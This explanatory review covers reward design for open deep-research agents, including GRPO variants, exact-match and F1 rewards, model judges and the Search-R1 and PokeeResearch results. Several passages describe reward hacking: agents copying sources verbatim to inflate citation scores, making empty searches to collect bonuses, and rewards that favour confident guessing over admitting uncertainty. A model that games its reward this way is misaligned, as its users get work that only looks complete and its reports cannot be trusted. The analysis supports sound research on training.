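# Reward design in open deep-research agents, 2025–2026

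## How open research agents are trained and where the reward enters

A deep-research agent is a language model that plans, searches, reads pages and then writes an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer closed versions. Since early 2025, universities and companies, many of them Chinese, have published methods for building open ones, often with the finished model and sometimes with the data and code. Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. To define this score, called the reward, the designers have to express the quality of research as a number, and many of the problems in training start with how they do this.

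How hard it is to score an agent's output depends on the kind of output. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), separates agents that find the right source and extract a short answer from agents that combine many sources into a structured report. A program can compare a short answer with a reference, but a report has no single correct version to compare it with.

### One rollout

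A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from first thought to final answer. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) includes this sample training question, shortened here: An officer who also governed a territory in western North America commanded a mounted unit at the time of a great mineral discovery, and his report on the discovery led to a commemorative coin. The unit later took a new name and joined a new division in the early 1920s. Which regiment did it change places with in the 1930s? The reference answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment.

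A rollout on this question might begin with the model writing, between "think" tags, that the discovery could be Californian gold, so the coin is a good place to start. The model then writes a search query between a second pair of tags. When the software around the model detects the closing tag, it stops the generation, runs the query and adds the results to the text between their own tags. The model continues from there. A page on the coin gives the year 1848 and the name of Colonel Richard Mason. Another search leads to his regiment, the First Dragoons, and another to its new name, the 1st Cavalry. A history of that regiment describes the exchange. The model writes "12th Cavalry Regiment" between "answer" tags, and the rollout ends.

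Projects differ in their tags and their limits on tool calls. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "search" tags for queries and "information" tags for results. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink, and the loop continues until the action budget runs out. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses one tag for all tool calls, with an attribute that selects web search, page browsing or a search of scientific papers. It also has a "cite" tag that wraps a claim in the final report and points to the snippet supporting it. Its agent may make at most 10 tool calls per rollout, while Alibaba allowed up to 128 when it tested Tongyi DeepResearch. A single reward at the end may therefore have to cover dozens of decisions.

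### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example rollouts token by token, usually from a stronger model. Shao and colleagues collected about 16,000 rollouts, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5. They discarded those with faulty tags and, for questions with a short reference answer, those that got the answer wrong. This kind of filtering is called rejection sampling.

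SFT is good at teaching conventions, such as how to call a tool, what a query looks like and where the answer goes. In a Huawei survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why projects rarely stop there. The model copies one way of breaking up a problem. It gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, because during SFT it always continues from the teacher's text. It also learns little from searches that return junk or sites that block access. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) produces its own rollouts with working tools. This stage requires questions and a reliable way to score the results, but no expert examples.

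DR Tulu's base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 31.9 on four report-writing benchmarks with the project's search tools and no further training, 53.9 after SFT and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. SFT produced the larger gain and took 136 GPU-hours, while the final reinforcement learning run took 27,000. Reinforcement learning without SFT still improved the base model greatly, but the result scored below runs that started from a model trained on only 5% of the SFT data. Not all projects use just these two stages. Search-R1 had no SFT stage, and Alibaba added a stage of training on synthetic agent data before SFT and reinforcement learning.

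A rollout also contains a lot of text that the model did not write. By default, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) sums over every token, including those in retrieved passages. A successful rollout would then make the model more likely to generate the Wikipedia paragraphs it had just read, and a failed one less likely, neither of which has anything to do with searching well. Jin and colleagues therefore mask tool outputs so that only tokens the model generated count in the loss. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask. Across seven question-answering datasets, it averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without, and the masked version did better on all seven. The comparison covers only one model and one training algorithm, but the gap is large, and DR Tulu adopted the same mask.

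### From rewards to updates

The usual algorithm in these projects is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares rollouts with one another. For each question the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

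$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable, a negative one less probable. Every token the model wrote in the rollout gets the same value. A pointless search in a successful rollout thus receives the same encouragement as the query that found the answer, and only repetition over many rollouts can separate the two.

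Suppose eight rollouts attempt the cavalry question and three get it right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G rollouts are correct. Here it is √15/8 ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

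Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed leaving out the division, which gives simply

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

or +0.625 and −0.375 in the example. Their variant has the name Dr. GRPO, and Alibaba's team uses the same undivided advantage for Tongyi DeepResearch. The choice matters most for lopsided groups:

| Correct out of 8 | With division: correct / wrong | Without division: correct / wrong |
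|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.500 / −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Liu and colleagues regard dividing by the standard deviation as a bias, because it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with 0/1 rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO, which divides by it, and to its square under Dr. GRPO, which does not. A question with one success in eight therefore carries about 66% of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, and about 44% under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight is not obviously harmful, since GRPO improved the hardest questions in Bay and Yearick's small simulation while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

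When a reward has several parts, dividing by the standard deviation can also make a minor part count as much as a correct answer. Suppose a recipe adds 0.1 for correct formatting, all eight answers are wrong, and three are correctly formatted. With division, those three get +1.29 and the rest get −0.77, the same values as if only those three had answered correctly. Without division, the values are +0.0625 and −0.0375. Alibaba avoids this problem by giving no format reward, reasoning that SFT has already taught the format.

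The first and last rows of the table are a problem for both versions. If all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of success on one rollout and G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but about 66% at p = 0.05. About two thirds of the groups sampled for such a hard question would therefore be wasted, and each rollout of a search agent involves many tool calls. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, with eight rollouts per question, hard questions produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Several projects therefore use dynamic sampling, which leaves out questions on which all rollouts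 succeed or all fail.

### What the rewards measure

GRPO works with any number as R_i. Six kinds of reward recur in the projects, and many recipes add several together with fixed weights.

The simplest reward compares strings. Search-R1 gives 1 if the text between the answer tags matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise; some other projects use F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. String matching is fast and takes little compute, but exact matching gives "12th Cavalry" a 0 when the reference is "12th Cavalry Regiment". A model judge, a second language model that reads both answers, can accept the shorter form, but it requires a model call for every rollout and introduces its own errors.

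Format rewards depend on whether the tags are in place and the tool calls are valid. Search-count rewards encourage the policy to look things up. DR Tulu divides the number of valid searches by three and caps the result at 1, so a fourth search adds nothing. For citation rewards, a judge checks whether the cited passages support the claims. Whole reports have no reference answer, so a judge can grade them against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "names the first paper to propose the method". The weighted results become the score.

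Each of these is a stand-in for something harder to measure, which leaves room for a reward hack, meaning behaviour that raises the training reward without improving what the designers wanted. Shao and colleagues give a simple example. An agent rewarded for precise citations can copy sentences word for word from the pages it retrieved and cite those pages. Its citation score goes up because the sources fully support every sentence, but the reader gets excerpts instead of a synthesis. The advantage formula uses only R_i, so it can't distinguish this behaviour from good research.

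### Why short answers came first

Li and colleagues ask for rewards that are inexpensive to compute, stable and objective, and questions with one short, checkable answer can provide them. Existing datasets already held many thousands of such questions, and language models could write harder ones. Most open projects therefore began with short-answer questions, although users of research agents often want reports. Training on short answers does not by itself teach an agent to write good reports. When Shao and colleagues tested open agents trained this way on their four report benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0 and Search-R1 only 14.9. Part of that gap reflects the models' size and age.

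The benchmarks divide along the same line. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to verify but hard to find. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that people wrote the questions and that the benchmark's makers confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, could not solve them. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4 in September 2025. By autumn 2026 the top entry on LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* leaderboard had scored 92.1, so the 2025 scores are useful for comparing training recipes but of little use for judging current agents. Even that comparison is rough because, as Chen, Ma and colleagues point out in *BrowseComp-Plus*, results depend on live search services whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

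*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is an older and broader benchmark of 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but require some mix of reasoning, web browsing, tool use and handling images or other media. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 70.9% two years later.

DeepResearch Bench tests the reports agents write for 100 PhD-level research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores. One covers report quality, including comprehensiveness, depth, readability and whether the report follows the instructions. The other covers the accuracy of citations and the number of effective ones per report. These two citation measures can rank agents differently. In the original results in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Perplexity's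 agent had 90% citation accuracy with about 31 effective citations per report, while Google's had 81% with about 111. Google's agent also led on report quality, with 48.9 against 47.0 for OpenAI's. But that two-point lead is weak evidence, because a Google model was the judge and Google's own agent had written the reference reports used in the scoring.

### The projects

Search-R1, from the University of Illinois, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google Cloud AI Research, was trained on short questions with string matching as the only reward. PokeeResearch (from the company Pokee AI), InfoSeek, Salesforce's SFR-DeepResearch and Alibaba's series of agents from WebDancer to Tongyi DeepResearch also started from short answers. Fathom-DeepResearch, from Fractal AI, rewards and penalizes the searches themselves, and CaRR rewards the chain of cited evidence behind a short answer. DR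 Tulu, led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, moved reinforcement learning to full reports, scored with rubrics that change during training. StepFun's Step-DeepResearch, DeepRubric, RubricEM and ArenaRL reward reports in other ways.

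## Search-R1: string-match rewards and agents that stop answering

Search-R1 makes a good baseline because its reward is simple. Jin and colleagues used only exact matching, with no format reward, because their models already followed the tag format. They also chose not to train a neural network as the grader, citing the extra computation and language models' sensitivity to the form of the reward in large training runs.

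The training questions came from two public datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. NQ contains queries people typed into Google, most of which need one lookup. HotpotQA questions usually combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. The search tool ran on a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the same query always returned the same passages. Its retriever, E5, matches queries and passages by meaning, and it returned the top three passages for each query. A rollout could contain at most four actions. The prompt required the model to reason between think tags every time it received new information, and then to search or answer.

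The string-match reward was enough to teach a model to search. Trained with it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.431 by exact match over seven datasets, compared with 0.276 for reinforcement learning without a search tool and 0.304 for an untrained model given retrieved passages with the question. The number of searches per rollout rose during training, although the reward gave no direct credit for searching.

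### Exact match and token F1

Exact match is a little less literal than it sounds. By the definition in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), the program first standardizes both strings, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and then gives 1 if the answer equals any of the accepted references. The usual alternative, token F1, counts shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot IN}{PN + RN}$$

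Here IN is the number of words the answer shares with the reference, PN is the number of words in the answer, and RN is the number in the reference. Missing words and extra words both lower the score.

One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks for the city and state in which the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The singer is Britney Spears, and the reference is "McComb, Mississippi". The two rewards would treat some possible answers like this:

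| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 2·1/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.67 |
| She was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 2·2/(6 + 2) = 0.50 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 2·1/(2 + 2) = 0.50 |
| Houston | 0 | 0 |

The padded answer in the third row is correct, but exact match gives it no credit. F1 gives it half credit, the same as an answer that names the wrong city in the right state. Projects such as PokeeResearch later switched to model judges, which can tell these two answers apart.

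In 2025 many projects moved from exact match to F1. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the switch from a comparison of three answer rewards on a 7B base model. A test answer counted as correct if it contained the reference. The F1-trained agent averaged 60.6 over three datasets and the exact-match agent 39.7. But the two were close on HotpotQA (65.4 and 62.0), and most of the gap came from 2WikiMultiHopQA (63.6 and 29.0), though both datasets were in the training data. That looks more like one run going wrong than a general weakness of exact match, although Song and colleagues suspect that exact match is too strict.

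Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, gave another reason. They observed that exact match led the policy to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. This is puzzling, because a long answer scores 0 under exact match as they define it. Song and colleagues saw the same padding under "cover" exact match, a looser rule under which padding can raise the score because any answer containing the reference is accepted.

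### Retraining Search-R1 with F1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, tested the switch under controlled conditions. They kept Search-R1's questions, retriever and rollout format, and varied the prompt, the reward and the learning algorithm separately. For the reward comparison they trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with PPO, using a shorter prompt than the original. The scores are averages over the same seven datasets:

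| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The 7B agent trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, even when measured by F1. The two 3B agents had nearly the same F1 scores.

F1 training also produced longer answers. In the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, their mean length was 2.85, against 2.42 with exact match, and their 90th percentile was 4, against 3 (the paper gives no unit, but words or tokens seem likely). Xu and colleagues think this bias towards length hurt the final scores. It can hardly be the main cause, since the penalties in the last row more than close the gap without addressing length. The bigger problem was the instability, which eventually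 made training collapse.

### Why the agents stopped answering

An agent's overall score is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. When the F1 runs collapsed, the share of questions answered dropped sharply while accuracy on those answers stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. For example, an agent that gets 40% of its answers right scores 0.40 if it answers every question, but 0.20 if it answers only half of them.

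They trace this to the reward, which is 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer. Suppose PPO's value network predicts a reward of 0.4 on some question. A rollout that ends in a wrong answer earns 0.4 less than predicted, so the update makes its tokens less likely. A rollout that never produces an answer is penalised in the same way. Because the reward doesn't favour a failed attempt over no attempt, the policy can drift towards not answering, which is simpler.

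Their fix breaks the tie with two small penalties:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the wrong answer is still 0.4 below expectation, but the missing answer is now 0.5 below. With this reward, training stayed stable. The 7B agent's F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.525, and the 3B agent's from 0.350 to 0.400.

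Other projects had broken the same tie earlier, perhaps without noticing that they needed to. The second stage of R1-Searcher's training subtracts 2 points for a format error such as a missing answer tag. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 for a malformed rollout and F1 otherwise. These penalties may partly explain why F1 worked for Song and colleagues and failed for Xu and colleagues. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), from the Search-R1 team, instead gave a reward of 0.4 for a wrong answer in the correct format. With GRPO, this raised the 7B base model's score from 0.350 to 0.420 but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 0.396 to 0.378. Too large a format reward made the policy concentrate on format at the expense of answers.

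The penalties clearly helped, but the tie between wrong answers and no answer can't fully explain the collapse. Exact match has the same tie and extends it to partly right answers, which also score 0, yet the exact-match run with the same prompt did not collapse. Answering also has a higher average reward than not answering, since some answers are right.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found that giving wrong answers and abstentions the same reward had the opposite effect, making agents abstain less. They allowed agents to abstain and removed the passages containing the answer from the corpus. The untrained 7B model abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training with Search-R1's exact-match recipe, it abstained on only 3–14%, depending on the random seed. Because wrong answers aren't penalised, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected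 reward than abstaining. An explicit abstention is not quite the same as a rollout that ends without an answer, but both receive a reward of 0.

The learning algorithm may therefore matter as much as the reward. Sun and colleagues trained on plain F1 with no format term, and their model kept producing well-formed responses. Their default algorithm was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO and doesn't use PPO's second network. Xu and colleagues took their REINFORCE settings from that project but report no run that combines REINFORCE with plain F1. Such a run could have shown whether F1 is unstable in general or only with PPO.

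*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes a similar collapse under GRPO, which the Search-R1 paper had already reported, to the optimizer. Correct rollouts become less probable during training even while the average reward is still rising. Many wrong rollouts begin with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout had. When the update makes the wrong rollouts less likely, it also suppresses the good searches in them. The model's output becomes increasingly random, and finally the updates grow so large that training breaks down. Response length and the rate of valid searches stay nearly constant until then. Xu and colleagues ran their F1 comparison with PPO, so this account doesn't directly explain their result, but it shows that a search agent can collapse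 without any flaw in what the reward measures.

### Piled-up think tags

The study's second failure occurred with Search-R1's original prompt and an exact-match reward. Late in training, the number of think tags per rollout rose sharply, responses grew longer and the score collapsed.

Sample rollouts show how this developed. Before the collapse, an agent asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs wrote three think blocks containing only "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007". In a fourth, it said it would search. After the search, it wrote "2017" in one block, left another empty and correctly answered 2017. After the collapse, an agent looked up the first Curious George book, found a passage giving 1941, and repeated "1941" in think blocks without answering. The reference answer was 1939, so answering 1941 would have earned zero, the same as not answering.

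In the period before the collapse, the number of think tags in a rollout had a correlation of 0.43 with its reward, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. (The main text describes this period as the last 10 steps before the collapse, the appendix as the last 100.) Xu and colleagues infer that the policy had found a shortcut. The reward did not count tags, but it came only at the end of the rollout, so if rollouts with extra tags happened to succeed more often, training would reinforce the tags along with the useful steps, and the next batch would contain more of them. This is plausible, but a moderate correlation can't show that the tags caused the collapse. Adding tags would also be a looser kind of reward hack than copying sources to raise a citation score, because the tags did not increase the reward by themselves.

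Xu and colleagues addressed the instability with a new prompt, the Fast Thinking template, which drops the instruction to reason between think tags and tells the model to answer directly from the search results. Training with PPO then stayed stable, and the average exact-match score rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7B model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3B model. On two of the harder datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, the 7B model did slightly worse than with the old prompt.

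Xu and colleagues also found that rollouts with more reasoning were less accurate. This is weak evidence that reasoning reduces accuracy, since harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may be involved.

### How much the new reward contributes

Xu and colleagues combined the shorter prompt, the F1 reward with penalties and REINFORCE into a recipe called Search-R1++. Its 7B agent scored 0.442 by exact match, against 0.403 for their reproduction of Search-R1. The 3B agent scored 0.331 against 0.289.

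Little of this gain comes from the reward. With the new prompt and REINFORCE, the plain exact-match reward reached 0.437 on the 7B model and 0.328 on the 3B model, so the new reward added 0.005 and 0.003. Differences that small could be noise, since the tables give one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs. The total improvement is 0.011 over the 0.431 that Jin and colleagues originally reported for their best 7B agent, a score Xu and colleagues could not reproduce. The penalties are better seen as a fix for F1 training under PPO, where they made a large difference, than as a general way to raise accuracy.

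The test conditions were also narrow. All the agents were Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and all searched the same old copy of Wikipedia with the same retriever. The questions were easy by later standards. The 7B agent trained with REINFORCE and exact match averaged 1.35 searches per question, and the 3B model made exactly one whatever the algorithm or dataset, while a BrowseComp question can take dozens. Most rollouts fail on such questions, so ties between wrong and missing answers should be much more common. Cutting down on explicit reasoning might also do real harm there, but the study tested neither possibility.

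### Gaming the penalties

Xu and colleagues concede that forcing actions could in theory invite reward hacking, but point to the better scores. Those scores don't rule it out, because both penalties depend only on whether an action took place. If the model already knows the answer to a question, answering at once earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while sending a meaningless query first and ignoring the results earns the full 1.0. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the model made such empty searches or how useful its searches were.

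Two later recipes make the reward for searching depend on the answer. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 for a search only if the F1 score is above zero. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) warns that rewarding tool use unconditionally could encourage redundant searches. It multiplies the search bonus by the answer reward, so the bonus is zero when the answer reward is zero, and the bonus stops growing after 30 tool calls. Both rules remove the incentive to search pointlessly before a wrong answer, but an agent that knows the right answer can still earn the bonus by making useless queries.

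A simpler way to avoid the penalty for a missing answer is to guess. An agent that searches and then gives no answer is penalized 0.1, while a wrong answer scores 0, so guessing always scores better than not answering, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Writing "not enough information" between the answer tags also avoids the penalty, but it scores 0 with no chance of scoring more. The reward therefore favors guessing over admitting uncertainty, even though an honest admission is usually more useful to a user than a confident error.

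Yang and colleagues change the prices. In their scheme a correct answer backed by the right source earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining on an answerable question earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

For example, if λ = 0.5, the agent should answer only when it is more than one-third sure. Exact match corresponds to λ = 0, so the agent should always guess.

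The reward for declining to answer is hard to set in practice. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with GRPO, without prior SFT, and varied only this reward. At 0, the agent declined 1.7% of questions. At 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got nothing right. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a single refusal among seven wrong answers the same advantage whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their λ, so they leave out the division.

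In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents were much less extreme when they started from a model with SFT. The researchers then set the reward for declining each question from an estimate of how often the model could answer it, and adjusted the reward during training when the agent declined too often or too rarely. In the best setting, the agent declined 19% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

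## PokeeResearch, InfoSeek and SFR-DeepResearch: judging short answers

A correct answer can come in many wordings, so several projects replaced exact match and F1 with a model judge. Pokee AI did this for PokeeResearch-7B, a search agent it released in October 2025. To see what string rules get wrong, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PokeeResearch*, compared F1 with the verdicts of Google's Gemini Flash on 1,176 answers. Their examples include these:

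| Question | Reference | Agent's answer | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a river | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 | yes |
| Which stanza? | 2 | Second | 0 | yes |
| Whose side was Ares on? | the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | yes |
| A composer's date of birth | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | no |
| Illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | no |

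F1 gives the wrong birthday two thirds of the full reward and the correct river length zero. The zero is a little odd because F1, as the paper defines it, removes punctuation before comparing answers. "1,472" should then match "1472" and earn 0.5, so the program may replace the comma with a space instead. Other examples reflect bad reference answers more than differences in wording. In one, the reference misspells the name of the wolf Akela as "akele". The examples also don't show how common such errors are.

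Shi and colleagues point out that string-matching rules have particular trouble with questions that have several answers. One benchmark question asks which African flags, read as matrices, have the same rank as Denmark's. The reference answer is "Benin and Madagascar". Exact match scores "Madagascar and Benin" as 0, while F1 scores "Benin" alone as 0.5.

A second reason to use judges in training is that the harder benchmarks use them for scoring. An agent trained on string matches is trained on a different measure from the one used to test it, and the two can give very different scores. When Wan and colleagues retested Search-R1's 7B agent with a judge and live web search, it averaged 74% over the seven datasets on which its developers had reported 43% by exact match. The live web and a different sample of questions probably explain part of that gap, but differences in wording between the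 agent's answers and the reference answers must explain some of it.

### PokeeResearch: F1 against a judge

In a February 2026 revision of the paper, the Pokee team compared two rewards by training the agent with F1 and, separately, with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. The judge gave better results, but the paper shows the gain only as curves. Over ten benchmarks, the project's base agent averaged 61.4% and its best agent averaged 71.1%. The best agent combined the judge with other changes, including a new learning algorithm and the removal of poor training questions, so the judge accounts for only part of that difference.

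The comparison also favours the judge somewhat, because a Gemini model graded the tests, so the F1 agent was tested on a measure it had never trained on. This is partly fair, since agreement in meaning is closer to what a user wants than shared words, but human grades on a sample of answers would have been better evidence.

The paper's abstract describes the reward as covering factual accuracy, citation faithfulness and instruction adherence, but the reward Wan and colleagues define covers much less. A judge receives the reference answer and the agent's answer and returns a yes or no, and a small format reward is added. Neither part checks citations, and in the revision, the agent's instructions forbid citations in the answer.

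### The bonus for a well-formed wrong answer

PokeeResearch gives a large reward for a correct answer, a small one for a wrong answer in the right format, and none for anything else. The team tested the small reward separately and found that it had almost no effect.

This is probably because the bonus can matter only while the policy still makes format errors. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the policy already gets the format right every time. If all eight rollouts are wrong, they all receive 0.1 and the advantages are still zero. If three are right, the gap between right and wrong shrinks from 1 to 0.9, which hardly changes the update. The Search-R1 team had seen larger effects, in both directions, from a much larger reward of 0.4 for well-formed wrong answers.

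### From GRPO to RLOO

PokeeResearch also dropped GRPO for RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 2/7 ≈ +0.71 and each wrong one gets 0 − 3/7 ≈ −0.43. These values are 8/7 times the advantages in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the two methods rank rollouts identically and give them the same relative weights.

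RLOO also differs from the team's GRPO setup in always using rollouts from the current policy. Both used 64 questions per step with eight rollouts each, but the GRPO setup updated the copy of the policy that generated rollouts only every eight steps, so many updates used rollouts from a slightly older model. Wan and colleagues report that GRPO's division by the standard deviation often made performance collapse when training went on long enough. They also saw faster learning with RLOO and suspect that the fresh rollouts were the reason.

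### InfoSeek: all or nothing

InfoSeek, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is mainly a method for producing hard questions. Software builds a tree of linked facts around an entity, and a language model turns the tree into a question. One question requires identifying a bird that has three subspecies, is at most about six inches long, and was named by a man who worked under his father from 1818 to 1824 and married a British artist. The answer is the russet sparrow, named by John Gould. The project made about 52,000 such questions for $572.

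The reward is as simple as the questions are elaborate. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, define it as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if format and answer are both correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Xia and colleagues consider this reward sufficient because the model has already learned the format during SFT. Alibaba's WebDancer instead adds format and answer scores with fixed weights. InfoSeek's reward definition doesn't specify whether a string rule or a judge decides that an answer is correct. In testing, Xia and colleagues used exact match for seven older datasets and a judge for BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of web pages.

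Training ran in two rounds, each with SFT followed by GRPO. Between rounds, the team used the first-round model to generate new example rollouts and kept 3,450 after filtering. The second round of reinforcement learning used 14,000 questions that the model had just failed. The resulting 3B agent scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, while the same base model scored only 3.0% after reinforcement learning on NQ and HotpotQA. This is strong evidence that the questions were good, but it provides little evidence about the reward because the project didn't vary it.

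### SFR-DeepResearch: long failures

Salesforce's *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) started from models that already had extensive training in reasoning: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It had no SFT stage. The researchers created new synthetic questions because existing ones were too easy for these models. OpenAI's research agent got less than 65% of the short-answer questions right, and an agent based on o4-mini could need up to 50 tool calls for one question.

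For short answers, a judge gives 1 if the answer agrees in meaning with the reference and 0 otherwise. (The training data also included report-writing tasks, which the same judge scored on several criteria and ranked within each group.) The unusual part of the recipe is in the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) \cdot T_i}$$

Here T_i is the number of steps in the rollout, and each step receives A_i. In the usual group of eight rollouts with three correct, without dividing by T_i, a correct rollout of 5 steps contributes 5 × 1.29 ≈ 6.5 to the update, and a wrong one of 40 steps contributes 40 × 0.77 ≈ 31 in the opposite direction. With the division, they contribute 1.29 and 0.77 regardless of length.

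Nguyen and colleagues introduced the division by length after an 8B agent trained without it made more and more tool calls while its training reward and its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, both fell. Many of the calls were exact repeats. Penalties and negative rewards for long failures didn't stop this. With the division, tool use grew moderately and scores improved.

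The reward fell, so the repeated calls are not a reward hack. The team attributes them to long rollouts dominating the update. That explains why long rollouts had so much influence, but it is less clear why failed rollouts would become more common when every step in them has a negative advantage. The cause may be the long successful rollouts, which had the same excess weight, because training would have reinforced every redundant call in them.

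The team also removed truncated and badly formatted rollouts from the training batches and kept the ratio of successes to failures within a set range. Without these measures, training was unstable and prone to collapse.

At least one model, QwQ-32B, gained more from a change in chat format than from reinforcement learning. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require combining several sources, it scored 58.0% with its standard chat format. Packing all earlier tool calls and results into a single message raised the score to 68.0% without further training, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.0%.

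### What each rule pays

The table compares the three rules with Search-R1's exact match. "Bad format" here means a formatting error that leaves the answer readable, such as a broken tag elsewhere in the response. A rollout without a readable answer counts as wrong.

| Rule | Right, good format | Right, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
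| PokeeResearch | large | large | small | 0 |
| InfoSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFR-DeepResearch | 1 | left out | 0 | left out |

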